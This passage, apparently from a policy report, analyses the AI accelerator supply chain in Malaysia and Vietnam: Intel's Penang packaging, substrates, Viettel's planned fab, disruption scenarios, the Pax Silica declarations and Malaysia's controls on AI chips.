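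TSMC's CoWoS usually joins the chips to an interposer first, then mounts the assembly on a board. An Intel executive claims in 聯合新聞網's *英特爾祭出先進封裝版摩爾定律 從9倍光罩挑戰40倍* that EMIB saves one assembly step and that it suits bigger packages because substrate makers work on large rectangular panels. The two methods differ less than this suggests, since CoWoS-L, the version used in Nvidia's B200, also uses small silicon bridges, as EMIB does.

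Intel seems to be ahead in package size, which engineers measure in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, about 8.6 cm². According to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾9倍光罩封裝啟動首批生產 三家記憶體廠HBM通過驗證*, Intel has begun the first production of a nine-reticle package for a customer. TSMC is producing five-reticle packages, developing nine-reticle ones and planning 14-reticle ones for 2028.

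Large packages are hard to make because they warp, and because they need more bridges. Suppose each bridge works with probability *p*, failures are independent, and one bad bridge ruins the board. With *n* bridges the yield is:

*Y = pⁿ*

A typical package today has 12 bridges, and each needs a 98.2% chance of working for the package to reach an 80% yield. The new package has more than 20 bridges. Even with only 20, each would need a 98.9% chance to reach the same yield, so the failure rate must fall by at least about 40%. Intel says its older EMIB boards reached yields well above 80% and that the new ones are ahead of target, but it hasn't given a yield for the new ones. A rival with the same machines could still take a year or more to get the failure rate this low.

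### How Foveros Direct stacks them

Intel's Foveros Direct stacks one chip on top of another. Each chip has copper pads set into an insulating surface, which Intel polishes until it is almost perfectly flat. A machine lines up the pads precisely and presses the chips together, which makes the insulating surfaces stick. Heat then expands the copper until the facing pads touch and fuse.

The pads can be much closer together because there is no solder to spread sideways. Zawya's *Intel Foundry gathers customers and partners, outlines priorities* (2025), an Intel press release, gives a spacing of under 5 micrometres for one version. Solder bumps are typically spaced 45 micrometres apart, and a spacing of 5 micrometres fits 81 times as many connections into the same area. But a speck of dust can hold the two surfaces apart, so this work needs a much cleaner room than ordinary packaging.

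Intel already uses Foveros Direct in its Xeon 6+ server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, but these are general-purpose processors, not accelerators. For AI, the main hope is to stack memory directly on a processor instead of placing it beside the processor, which would let data move faster. That is still at the research stage, so EMIB matters more for accelerators this decade.

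### Which accelerators will use Penang?

Nobody has publicly said that a particular accelerator will be packaged in Penang. Intel has named three outside customers for EMIB: Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and the network-equipment maker Cisco (聯合新聞網, *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*). Microsoft's agreement, announced in November, covers chips it designs for its own data centres. The companies did not disclose the volume, duration or price (*Intel-Aktie zieht an*).

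The nine-reticle package is better evidence of AI work. Intel has approved HBM from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for it, according to IT之家's *英特尔认证三星、SK 海力士、美光三家 HBM 供应商，启动先进封装生产*, and a package that large with HBM is very likely an AI accelerator. Intel expects volumes to rise in 2027 but hasn't named the customer. The first units probably come from New Mexico, where Intel already does this kind of packaging in volume.

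Other customers are only rumoured so far. DonanımHaber's *Intel'de tarihi an* lists Nvidia's future Feynman chip, a Google processor and Amazon's Trainium 3, but notes that Intel has confirmed none of them. Jacobs's *Intel is in talks with Google and Amazon to power AI chips* reports that Intel's finance chief said the company was close to packaging deals worth billions of dollars a year. If one of these deals became a firm order for Penang, Malaysia would have a real place in the accelerator supply chain.

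Malaysia may already have a small role in the AI chip supply chain. In September, it received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports. Intel's new plant there had not yet started, so most of the memory must have gone to Intel's older plants, another packager or a trading company.

### Who could take over from Penang?

Intel's plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, is the obvious substitute for Malaysia's packaging plants. In May 2021, Intel announced a $3.5 billion investment that included turning an idle fab there, Fab 9, into a packaging plant. The plant opened 32 months later (Intel, 2024). Converting another empty building today might take Intel about as long.

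A packaging company could add capacity faster if it had spare room in a working plant, but it would still need machines. Intel has allowed two years to equip a finished building in Penang, which gives a rough idea of how long that takes. In an emergency, a packaging company would pay for quicker deliveries and run its existing lines harder.

Contractors could take some of the work. According to TrendForce, the American packager Amkor has installed EMIB at its Songdo plant in South Korea, and Intel says Amkor's expansion is on schedule. The bridges and boards come mostly from outside Malaysia, so suppliers could send them to Songdo or New Mexico instead. Moving a product to TSMC would be slower, because the customer would have to redesign the package, and TSMC might have no free capacity.

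Intel might need about a year to replace Penang's output if Penang is one of several packaging sites, since the others could share the extra work. Two years is more likely if Penang does most of Intel's packaging, because the other sites would have to multiply their output.

### Substrates in Kulim and memory in Penang

In Kulim, about 40 km from Penang, the Austrian company AT&S makes substrates, the boards that go under chips, for AMD's high-performance processors, according to The Business Times' *As Malaysia's chip goals morph into a multi-state model*. Every accelerator needs a substrate, but AMD also sells server processors, and it isn't clear how many of Kulim's substrates are for accelerators.

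Substrates could give Malaysia more leverage than the simple packages it is known for. A substrate for a large processor has many layers and thousands of connections, and customers approve it for a particular chip. A shortage of these substrates held back processor production in 2021. But AT&S, which makes substrates for AMD in Kulim, also has plants in Austria and China, and Japanese and Taiwanese rivals such as Ibiden and Unimicron make substrates at least as advanced. If the Kulim plant closed, AMD would probably have a difficult few months and then buy more from the others.

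Micron assembles and tests flash memory, memory modules and storage drives in Penang. Flash packages contain stacks of chips, but wires along the edges usually connect them, which is much easier than stacking HBM. In 2024, Micron reportedly considered making HBM in Malaysia, but it put its new HBM packaging plant in Singapore. Micron could do Penang's assembly and testing elsewhere, as it could with the work at its Indian plant.

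### Does any Malaysian company own something critical?

The government wants Malaysia to own more of the technology it works with. Its National Semiconductor Strategy, published in May 2024, promises at least RM25 billion of public money (about $6.4 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates). The strategy's targets include 60,000 trained engineers and $125 billion of investment, according to CNA. Public money would be about 5% of that investment, whereas India's first programme offered to pay half the cost of a plant. Malaysia can spend less because companies already want to be there, but it also gets less say over what they build.

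Training engineers should help the companies that employ them. At first these will mostly be foreign, as they are in India, though some engineers will leave to start their own.

In March 2025, Malaysia agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for access to some of its processor designs and for training. A Malaysian company can use these designs as the basis of its own chip and save years of work. But Arm owns them and licenses similar ones around the world, so Malaysia can't withhold them from anyone. The designs are also mainly for general-purpose processors, which work beside accelerators in a server. A Malaysian company would probably still need TSMC to make its chips, as Indian and Saudi designers would.

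The packaging consortium is closer to the AI supply chain. In July 2026 the government approved a grant of RM92 million over two years for five local companies, which will add RM93.8 million, according to TechNode Global. The aim is to move local companies "beyond basic assembly and testing" (The Star, *RM185mil to drive advanced chip packaging*, 2026). The combined funding is about $47 million, less than 2% of what Intel plans to spend on equipping Penang. That could pay for a pilot line and some useful designs, but not for a factory large enough to matter to Nvidia.

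*Advanced Packaging*, by the government's investment agency, MIDA, admits that Malaysian companies must do more than follow customers' instructions, and that the country has never tried anything like this consortium. The table covers three of the five members.

| Company | What it does | Who else does it? |
|---|---|---|
| SkyeChip | Designs circuits that connect processors to HBM and to each other | Synopsys, Cadence, Rambus |
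| Inari | Packages and tests chips, many of them for phone radios | ASE, Amkor and many others |
| Pentamaster | Makes automation and test machines | Many, including Advantest and Teradyne in testing |

SkyeChip is the most interesting of the three because every accelerator needs a circuit to exchange data with its memory, and a Malaysian company would own the design. If a major accelerator used SkyeChip's circuit, redesigning the chip to replace it might take a year. As with India's chip designers, though, withholding the design would delay the next chip but not stop production of the current one. No Malaysian company seems to be the only supplier, or even one of only two suppliers, of anything an accelerator needs.

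### Two versions of 2030

Any figure for Penang's share of accelerator packaging in 2030 is a guess. Analysts count CoWoS in wafers, but EMIB uses panels, so the two are easier to compare in dollars. If a wafer's worth of CoWoS packaging sells for $10,000, the 1.3 million wafers of capacity that DIGITIMES estimated for 2026 would be worth $13 billion a year. If the market then triples by 2030, it would be worth $39 billion a year. Tripling is a cautious assumption by recent standards, since *Intel-Aktie zieht an* reports that TSMC expected its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027.

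In one scenario for 2030, Penang is one of several packaging sites and packages 5% of the world's accelerators. In the other, Intel has won large orders from several AI companies and does most of the packaging for them in Penang, so Penang's share is 20%. Stocks last three months in both scenarios, as in the earlier examples.

| | One of several sites | Intel's main site |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accelerator packaging | 5% | 20% |
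| Yearly packaging revenue this implies | About $2 billion | About $8 billion |
| Replacement time | 1 year | 2 years |
| Lost output if rivals replace it all at once | 0.04 years (2 weeks' worth) | 0.35 years (18 weeks' worth) |
| Lost output if rivals replace it steadily | 0.01 years (under 1 week's worth) | 0.15 years (8 weeks' worth) |

The 18-week figure comes from 0.20 × (2 − 0.25) = 0.35 years. This loss is about nine times as large as the loss from a single minor site, because both the share and the gap are bigger. AI companies could tolerate losing two weeks' output, but losing 8 to 18 weeks' output would disrupt their plans for a year or more, and they would ask their governments to act.

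The smaller version looks more likely. Intel's finance chief has forecast packaging revenue "well north of $1 billion", according to Jacobs, and not all of it will come from accelerators or from Penang. Machines worth $2.7 billion are also very unlikely to bring in $8 billion a year, so Penang would probably need several more rounds of investment to become a 20% supplier. The US government owns part of Intel and has paid for packaging lines in New Mexico, and it would presumably prefer the next round to go there.

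Malaysia's own target is also modest. TechNode Global reports that the government wants 7% of the world's advanced packaging market by 2035. That market includes phone and laptop chips, so Malaysia could hold 7% of it and a larger share of accelerator packaging, but the target doesn't suggest that officials expect anything close to 20%.

A larger role for Malaysia is still plausible. Intel has long intended Penang to be its largest site for 3D packaging, the plant there has 710,000 square feet of cleanroom, and local engineers have decades of experience. If CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, stays in short supply, AI companies will want a second supplier.

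Intel's lead in very large packages might also make Penang harder to replace for a while, because a customer whose accelerator needed nine reticles couldn't yet go to TSMC. But that advantage should be gone before 2030 if TSMC keeps to its schedule.

### What Kuala Lumpur could withhold

Malaysia's **power to withdraw** is stronger than Abu Dhabi's because the plant is on Malaysian soil. Intel's new campus is in the Bayan Lepas free trade zone (TechNave, 2026), and its products have to leave through Malaysian ports and airports. The government could cut off the electricity, hold shipments at customs or refuse export permits, much as China did with Nexperia's packaging plant.

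Besides removing packaging capacity, a ban would trap customers' chips inside the plant. If packaging takes eight weeks, as Epoch AI assumes, a site with 20% of the market would hold about 1.6 weeks of the world's accelerator output at any time. TSMC and the memory makers would have to make those processors and HBM stacks again.

Malaysia couldn't withhold the technology, though. Intel has the recipes and designs, and makes the bridges in New Mexico. Malaysia could close the plant, or seize it and use up the parts inside, but it couldn't make new EMIB packages for long without Intel's bridges, the customers' processors and imported HBM.

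Some milder measures would be easier to use. Bernama reports that a new incentive scheme includes support tailored to advanced packaging, and the government could attach conditions to that support. The government might ask Intel to keep records of every accelerator it packages, or to let inspectors count them as they leave the plant. Intel could accept such terms without losing a customer, and the records or counts would help a coalition that wanted to track chips.

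An outright export ban would seriously harm Malaysia. SpaceDaily describes the United States as the country's third-largest market for chip exports, and Washington could respond with tariffs or limits on AI chips for Malaysian data centres. Dozens of other foreign companies would wonder whether their plants were next. Many of them came because Malaysia was stable and stayed out of great-power disputes, and a ban could do lasting damage to that reputation.

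Malaysia will gain bargaining power as Intel's machines arrive, so in 2029 it will be able to ask for more in return for joining a coalition than it can today. Until the machines arrive, Intel can put them somewhere else, as its 2025 pause showed. By the end of 2028, Intel should have spent more than $5 billion on a plant it can't move, and its customers may have accelerators that depend on that plant.

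## Will Vietnam move beyond assembly and testing?

Vietnam has already moved a little beyond assembly and testing by making substrates, the boards that go under large processors. A Samsung company in the northern province of Thai Nguyen has mass-produced them since 2024 and is spending heavily to make more for AI chips. The government also wants a fab, which Viettel, a military-run telecoms and defence group, is responsible for building. The site near Hanoi had no buildings in October 2026, so Viettel will probably miss its target of trial production by the end of 2027. The rest of the industry consists mostly of foreign plants that package and test ordinary chips.

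### What the foreign plants package and test

Intel's plant in Ho Chi Minh City is the company's largest for assembly and testing, and has mainly handled PC processors. In July 2025 Intel said it would move its packaging work in Costa Rica to Vietnam and Malaysia. The Costa Rican plant handled server processors, so the Ho Chi Minh City plant may now handle some of the general-purpose processors used in AI servers, though Intel does its advanced packaging elsewhere.

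Amkor, an American contractor, opened a plant in Bac Ninh in October 2023. According to VNS's *$1.6 billion semiconductor plant inaugurated in Bắc Ninh*, it plans to invest $1.6 billion there by 2035, starting with $520 million for system-in-package work, and may eventually employ 10,000 people. Such packages usually go into phones, watches and cars rather than AI accelerators. Amkor installed Intel's EMIB technology, which accelerators use, in South Korea. Hana Micron, a South Korean contractor, packages memory in northern Vietnam. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Hana Micron was investing about $930 million there, mostly for older kinds of memory, because customers wanted to move work out of China.

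Samsung Electronics is building a bigger plant in Thai Nguyen, next to its phone factories, to test memory chips. The reported investment rose from $1.5 billion in May (The Nation, *Samsung advances US$1.5bn Vietnam chip testing plant for 2027*) to $4.09 billion in October (UA.News, *Samsung to invest $4.09 billion in chip testing in Vietnam*), but the plan has hardly grown. The October figure includes about $2.5 billion of future profits that Samsung would reinvest in Vietnam, which the May report had already mentioned as a possibility.

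Samsung's plant will only do the final test on DRAM and flash memory that the company has packaged in South Korea. A South Korean professor quoted by UA.News expects Samsung to keep HBM in South Korea. But the plant's planned capacity is large. Samsung's permit application lists 153.3 billion gigabits of DRAM a year, or about 9.6 billion chips of 16 gigabits each. If the world makes about 20 million DRAM wafers a year, with a thousand such chips on each, that is nearly half of all DRAM. That seems too high for a plant that handles mature memory, so the figure may be a theoretical maximum. Even a fraction of it would include a lot of memory that could go into AI servers.

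### Samsung's substrates are the closest link to AI chips

Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a sister company, decided in 2021 to spend $850 million on substrate lines in Thai Nguyen, and mass production began in the second quarter of 2024, according to Soha's *Chaebol Hàn Quốc sắp rót gần 48.000 tỷ đồng vào Thái Nguyên*. In September 2026 the company announced a further $1.85 billion expansion, due to start operating by June 2030. Vietnam Investment Review's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to add $1.85 billion semiconductor investment in Thai Nguyen* reports that large technology companies are helping to pay for the expansion and have guaranteed orders.

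There is at least a fair chance that Vietnam already supplies substrates for an AI accelerator. 아시아경제's *삼성전기, 베트남에 1.8조 투자…'반도체 기판' 증설로 캐파 더 키운다* reported in April that Samsung Electro-Mechanics would supply the substrate for Groq 3, an Nvidia chip for running trained AI models. At the time, the company made this type of substrate only in Thai Nguyen, Vietnam, and Busan, South Korea. Nobody seems to have said which site makes the Groq 3 substrates.

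The company's president said in the spring that demand for its server substrates exceeded capacity by more than 50%. Its packaging-substrate lines had been running at only 70% of capacity, so the shortage is presumably in the largest and most complex boards.

South Korea will get most of that difficult work. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is spending $3.14 billion on its plant in Sejong, where the new lines should start mass production in September 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to invest $3.14 bil. for substrate plant in Sejong* (2026). Sejong will make the most valuable boards, while Thai Nguyen will mainly supply volume. But Thai Nguyen already makes advanced substrates and has permission to make very large ones, according to Soha's *Đại bàng Samsung 'hé mở' kế hoạch 5 tỷ USD*.

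LG Innotek, another South Korean company, similarly plans to make substrates at a $1 billion plant in Haiphong from mid-2028 and keep its most valuable production at home. Vietnam Investment Review's *Foreign investors pour billions into Vietnam's semiconductor sector* also describes a Haiphong line for optical modules, which carry data between servers, with a target of 100,000 a month. These projects bring Vietnam closer to AI hardware than its packaging plants do, but the foreign owners still decide which products to make there.

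### Is Vietnam on course for 8–9% of world capacity?

BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, predicted in a May 2024 report that Vietnam's share of the world's assembly and test capacity would rise from 1% or less in 2022 to 9% in 2032. The report's chart appears to show 8%, which is probably why people often quote "8–9%".

The forecast draws on industry databases, US government material and BCG's analysis, but the report doesn't show the calculation. According to the report, the growth of new locations depends on skilled workers, reliable power and water, the rule of law and competitive incentives. In the forecast, emerging markets as a group would gain only 7 percentage points, from 20% to 27%. Vietnam alone would gain 7 or 8 points, so the rest of the group could gain nothing overall.

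There is little evidence since then. SEMI (2025) still put Vietnam at 1% in September 2025 and expected 8–9% by 2030, two years sooner than BCG. Both numbers may be copied from BCG. If the 1% is right, Vietnam's share has to grow by about 35% a year to reach 8% in 2032, in addition to keeping up with the industry's global growth. Its chip revenue is projected to grow by roughly 10%, from over $21 billion in 2025 to $23 billion in 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam’s semiconductor revenue projected to exceed 23 billion USD in 2026* (2026).

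Revenue is a poor measure of capacity, and Samsung's test plant could raise Vietnam's share quickly from late 2027. But reaching 8% or 9% by 2032 would probably require several more plants of that size. Under current plans, a share of a few per cent seems more likely, and Vietnam could reach that without packaging any accelerators.

### A fab without buildings

Viettel broke ground on Vietnam's first semiconductor fab at Hoa Lac Hi-Tech Park on 16 January 2026, on assignment from the Ministry of National Defence. Evertiq's *Viettel breaks ground on Vietnam’s first semiconductor fab* (2026) describes a 27-hectare site whose chips would go into aerospace, telecoms, cars and medical devices. Politicians seem to have set the date for pilot production. In August 2025, then prime minister Pham Minh Chinh said Vietnam had to design, make and test some chips by 2027 at the latest, according to VOVWORLD's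 *チン首相：「遅くとも2027年までに半導体チップの設計・製造・試験を実現」*.

| | Plan in January 2026 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Finished by the end of 2027 | No buildings |
| Process | 32nm | Viettel has removed 32nm from its website |
| Technology partner | Transfer complete by the end of 2027 | None disclosed |
| Lithography machines | No supplier named | Months of talks with ASML, but no deal |
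| Pilot production | By the end of 2027 | Unlikely by then, according to a person with direct knowledge |
| Improving the process | 2028–2030 | Not started |

The October findings come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Vietnam’s first chip plant unlikely to meet 2027 target*. Reuters reporters found the site covered in wild vegetation, and satellite images confirmed that nothing had been built. The person with direct knowledge blamed Viettel's inexperience and slow government funding. Viettel replied that the project was "progressing in line with the established plan and schedule". On 4 December, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Từ thiết kế đến chế tạo, Viettel đầu tư dài hạn* (2026) still described the project as under way.

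The empty site is stronger evidence than the reply. If construction began in January 2027 and went as fast as at VSMC in Singapore, Viettel's fab would make its first samples in late October 2028. Viettel has never built a fab, while VSMC's parent had run several, so 2029 or 2030 is a more realistic date for first samples.

Viettel hasn't published a budget for its fab, but the authorities have estimated about $1.3 billion. In 2025 the government offered to pay 30% of the cost of a first small fab, up to about $391 million, if it was producing by the end of 2030, according to MGR Online's *เวียดนามจ่อลงทุนกว่า 501 ล้านดอลล์ สร้างโรงงานผลิตชิปเซมิคอนดักเตอร์*. A $1.3 billion project is almost exactly the largest that could get the full 30%, so the estimate may reflect the subsidy cap more than the fab's likely cost. At VSMC's cost per wafer of capacity, $1.3 billion would buy capacity for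 about 7,000 wafers a month, a seventh of what Tata plans at Dholera.

### Who will supply the recipe and the machines?

Viettel needs a technology licence unless it intends to develop a process alone, which would leave it no realistic chance of meeting its dates. Reuters reported in 2023 that Vietnamese officials had discussed a fab with GlobalFoundries and PSMC, but neither company has announced a deal, and PSMC later licensed its processes to Tata. If Viettel chose a 32nm process, it would probably find few contract chipmakers with one to license, because TSMC largely skipped that generation in favour of 28nm.

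The machines may need export licences. The talks with ASML cover a deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine, the generation before EUV, but Reuters couldn't establish which model. A 32nm process normally needs immersion DUV, which prints finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export even some of its older immersion machines. Nikon also makes immersion machines, but Japan controls their export too.

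Viettel's military ownership could make an export licence harder to get. The company can't easily promise purely civilian use when its chip designs serve radar and military communications, and a Dutch official would have to consider where the chips might end up. An EU arms embargo would trigger much stricter rules, but Vietnam is not under one, and no source has blamed export controls for the delay. Money, inexperience and the lack of a partner are enough to explain it. If the Netherlands approves the sale, it could attach conditions on use and servicing that would give it some control over the fab later.

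### What Vietnamese companies can do already

FPT, Vietnam's largest IT group, began trial operations at a chip test plant in Bac Ninh on 3 November. The plant will start with testing, though news reports often describe it as a testing and packaging plant. It has six lines and a designed capacity of 300 million chips a year, and its first order comes from a South Korean company, according to Tuoi Tre News' *300-million-chip testing plant enters trial operations in Vietnam* (2026). At full output, Tata's plant in Assam would handle that many chips in about six days. Intel's cleanroom in Penang is about 41 times as large as the entire FPT plant, which covers 1,600 square metres.

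FPT plans to add 18 test lines between 2028 and 2030, along with conventional and then advanced packaging, according to SGGP's *Strategic alliance forms to complete VN’s closed semiconductor ecosystem*. FPT is also working with Viettel on 28nm to 32nm AI chips for cameras and drones. The chips would run small models inside a device and be far too weak for a data centre.

The armed forces might want a fab anyway, to protect sensitive chip designs. Viettel's latest chip encrypts data for government and defence agencies, but an outside foundry makes it at 28nm. The Business Times' *Vietnam’s domestic chip push gains ground as Viettel, FPT unveil new capabilities* (2026) reports that Viettel's engineers had to protect the design against leaks and copying before they handed it over. A domestic fab would remove that risk if it could make the chip.

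The national strategy of September 2024 is much broader. On paper, Vietnam has nearly reached most of its 2030 targets.

| | Target for 2030 | Late 2026 | Target for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs | At least 1, small | None | At least 3 |
| Packaging and test plants | 10 | 14 projects | 20 |
| Chip-design companies | 100 | About 86 | 300 |
| Yearly revenue | $25 billion | About $23 billion | $100 billion |

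These targets are the easier ones because foreign companies can meet them. The strategy also calls for 10–15% of 2030 revenue to be value added in Vietnam, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam's semiconductor industry enters new strategic phase*. That would be $2.5–3.75 billion a year, so even if the plan succeeds, most of the value will come from elsewhere.

### A fab as a road

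Some people in Vietnam's industry support the fab without expecting a profit. Nguyen Thanh Yen, who runs the Hanoi branch of the South Korean design firm CoAsia Semi, said that "a fab built today will almost certainly lose money". He compared it to a road the country will need sooner or later, according to The Business Times' *Vietnam takes first leap into chip fabrication with Viettel-led fab*.

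He is probably right about the losses. Writing off $1.3 billion over ten years costs $130 million a year. If the fab sold half of its 7,000 wafers a month at the 2020 price for 28nm wafers, it would take in about $122 million a year, which would not cover the write-off even before paying for staff, power or chemicals.

The case for the fab as infrastructure is mixed. Chinh said it would let design companies and universities test their ideas sooner (Vietnam Investment Review, *Viettel starts construction of semiconductor chip production plant*, 2026). That would help if the fab offered a process these groups wanted and ran small batches quickly, but they can already order trial chips from foundries abroad. He also linked the fab to the goal of training 50,000 chip-design engineers by 2030, but designers mostly need software and experienced colleagues. A small fab is better at training process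 engineers, though it would have room for only hundreds of them. Perhaps the best argument for running the fab at a loss is that those engineers could be valuable to a second one.

### What would happen if the plants stopped?

Vietnam is not known to package any accelerators. It probably makes a small share of the substrates used in them, and that share could grow after 2030. It may also soon test a large share of the world's ordinary DRAM.

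Testing capacity is quick to replace. Samsung plans to start each line in Thai Nguyen about three to five months after the first machines arrive, according to Soha's *Việt Nam đón 'đại bàng' công nghệ Hàn Quốc*. It already tests memory in South Korea and China. If Thai Nguyen tested 30% of the DRAM that AI servers use, Samsung needed five months (0.42 years) to replace that capacity, and stocks lasted three months (0.25 years), the loss would be 0.30 × (0.42 − 0.25) = 0.05 years of output, or under three weeks' worth. AI companies could reduce the loss further by outbidding phone and laptop makers for DRAM.

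Substrates would take longer to replace. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is allowing two years to expand in Sejong, where it already has a plant. If Thai Nguyen supplied 10% of accelerator substrates, an invented and fairly generous figure, losing it would reduce AI chip supply by 0.10 × (2 − 0.25) = 0.175 years' worth, or about nine weeks' worth. If rivals replaced the supply steadily, the loss would be about four weeks' worth. That is more than the estimates for interposers from Dholera or GlobalFoundries, but well below the estimate for Penang if it became Intel's main site.

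Vietnam's government has some **power to withdraw** these substrates, because it could close the plant or hold its exports at the port. But Samsung has committed more than $23 billion to Vietnam, much of it for phones and other electronics, and closing one Samsung plant would put the others at risk. Losing those other factories would be a larger danger to Vietnam than losing its chip exports. Chips made up only about 6% of Vietnam's goods exports in 2023, compared with 26% of Malaysia's in 2024, according to Moody's figures in TechNode Global.

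Hanoi would have much more control over Viettel's fab, since the state owns the company. But the fab's first customers would probably be Vietnam's armed forces and telecoms networks, so withholding its chips would mostly hurt Vietnam.

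## Would these states join a coalition, and why might one want them anyway?

India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have signed Pax Silica, the US-led declaration on AI supply chains, and Malaysia says it is open to joining. Signing shows that the three countries want to work with Washington, but not that they would limit AI, because the declaration sets no limits on it. The three signatories seem to have joined mainly for chips, investment and better relations with the United States. A coalition that restricted AI might have fewer chips to offer them.

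A coalition might want these states even if it could replace everything they supply. They host data centres, and smugglers may move chips through their ports. In time they could make or package chips for countries outside the coalition. The suppliers can prevent some of this by attaching conditions to the chips they sell, but Malaysia's experience in 2026 suggests such conditions work badly without the host government's help.

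### What the signatories have promised

The Pax Silica Declaration, which appears in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is short and general. Its signatories "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor", but accept no production limits, inspections, deadlines or penalties. They support cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" on export controls, so each government keeps its own rules. They also say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which would mean more chips for members.

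Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the initiative, also said in June that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

On 15 November, ten of the participants signed a second, somewhat more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The ten agree on which technologies and infrastructure they want to protect from theft, illicit transfer and hostile control, and they plan five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation and one on security. These groups might be a useful starting point for a coalition that wanted to track chips, but nobody has yet promised to record where chips go.

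Counts of Pax Silica's signatories differ slightly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) gives seven at the launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. According to a guide on the legal site Mondaq, written after late July, the State Department listed 24. The only signatories from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to the same guide, were Singapore and the Philippines, so Malaysia and Vietnam had not signed by then.

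Saudi Arabia's membership is harder to check. The June list in The National and another from the Italian site Startmag name 23 members between them, not including Saudi Arabia. It could be one of the one or two members missing from both lists, but a Saudi signature would probably have made the news.

| State | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Signed 12 January 2026 | Signed |
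| UAE | Signed January 2026 | Signed |
| India | Signed February 2026 | Signed |
| Philippines | Signed April 2026 | Not signed |
| Malaysia | Not signed; "open to joining" in late November | Not signed |
| Vietnam | Not signed, on the latest lists | Not signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Apparently not signed | Not signed |

The list of signatories is a poor guide to who matters in chipmaking. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls Taiwan perhaps the most indispensable American partner in AI and chips, but Taiwan has signed neither declaration and only endorsed the principles in a joint statement in January. The Netherlands signed the first declaration but not the second. Of the five places with the key companies, only the United States, Japan and South Korea have signed both declarations.

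### What India and the Gulf states get from joining

Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration's Pax Silica agreement* (2026) reports that Helberg has called Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", and describes it as part of a wider effort to stop allies working with China. The UAE mainly wants American chips to fill a 5 GW campus, and a few months after it signed, Washington removed the licence requirement for some Emirati buyers. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that the two governments held the first meeting of a joint AI working group in April. Signing may have helped, but the UAE had already promised huge investments in the United States, so it might well have got the chips anyway.

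Qatar's reasons are less clear. It has gas money to invest, and it relies on the United States for its defence, so signing a non-binding declaration was an easy way to please an important ally.

Signing the declarations hasn't protected anyone from American export controls. On 16 November, the day after the San Francisco ceremony, the Commerce Department released a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore had signed both declarations. Israel had too, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule will also disrupt its chip designers, because they cannot qualify as "authorized" designers and will need individual approval. Designers qualify only if their headquarters are in Taiwan or in certain groups of countries. India has been in one of these groups since 2018, so its designers should be eligible.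 Malaysia and the Gulf states are in none of them, so their new design companies would also need approval.

India was not a founding member of Pax Silica, but it signed in February. Asia Society (2026) says it brought chip designers, the capacity to process critical minerals, and political weight as a member of the Quad, its grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Indian media presented Pax Silica as a chip alliance, but the State Department has always said it is more about AI.

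India has avoided alliances for most of its independent history, and it belongs to BRICS alongside China and Russia. Pax Silica fits easily with this because it doesn't require India to give up any other partner. A binding agreement with inspectors would be much harder for Delhi to accept.

India's record on nuclear agreements is the best precedent. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair because the treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids everyone else to become one. A chip agreement that gave votes only to established suppliers would look similarly unfair to India. But India has accepted inspections in return for nuclear supplies. International inspectors visit reactors that it imported. In 2008, after India agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to inspection, the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell to India but did not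 admit it to the group.

### Malaysia complies with Washington and keeps trading with Beijing

Malaysia has joined the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, along with six other ASEAN members, and is developing a national AI cloud with the United States. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told the South China Morning Post in November that he was also open to joining Pax Silica and didn't expect Beijing to object, according to The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026). On 26 November, The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) described Malaysia as determined not to take sides, though it said this would not be easy.

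Malaysia's own controls on AI chips began before the American rule. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring permits for high-performance American AI chips. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* says the permits cover chips "entering or leaving" the country, and The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* adds chips in transit. The ministry's announcement referred to export, transshipment and transit, so it seems to have left out chips that arrive and stay.

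This gap became a problem in 2026. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had no complete record of who was buying these chips, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's Malaysian customers and wondered how it could expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without one. Customs officers can refuse a permit to someone who applies, but smugglers won't apply, and officers can't tell which chips are missing without knowing which ones arrived.

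The government has started to collect the information itself. Data centres will have to disclose the AI chips they import and the power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials can use the power records to check the chip declarations. Humain's 6,000 B300 chips in Saudi Arabia need 14 MW, or about 2.3 kW each, so if an owner declares 1,000 such chips in a hall, it should draw around 2.3 MW. If it draws 10 MW, it may contain undeclared chips. Many data centres also hold ordinary servers, so officials would need separate meters for the AI halls.

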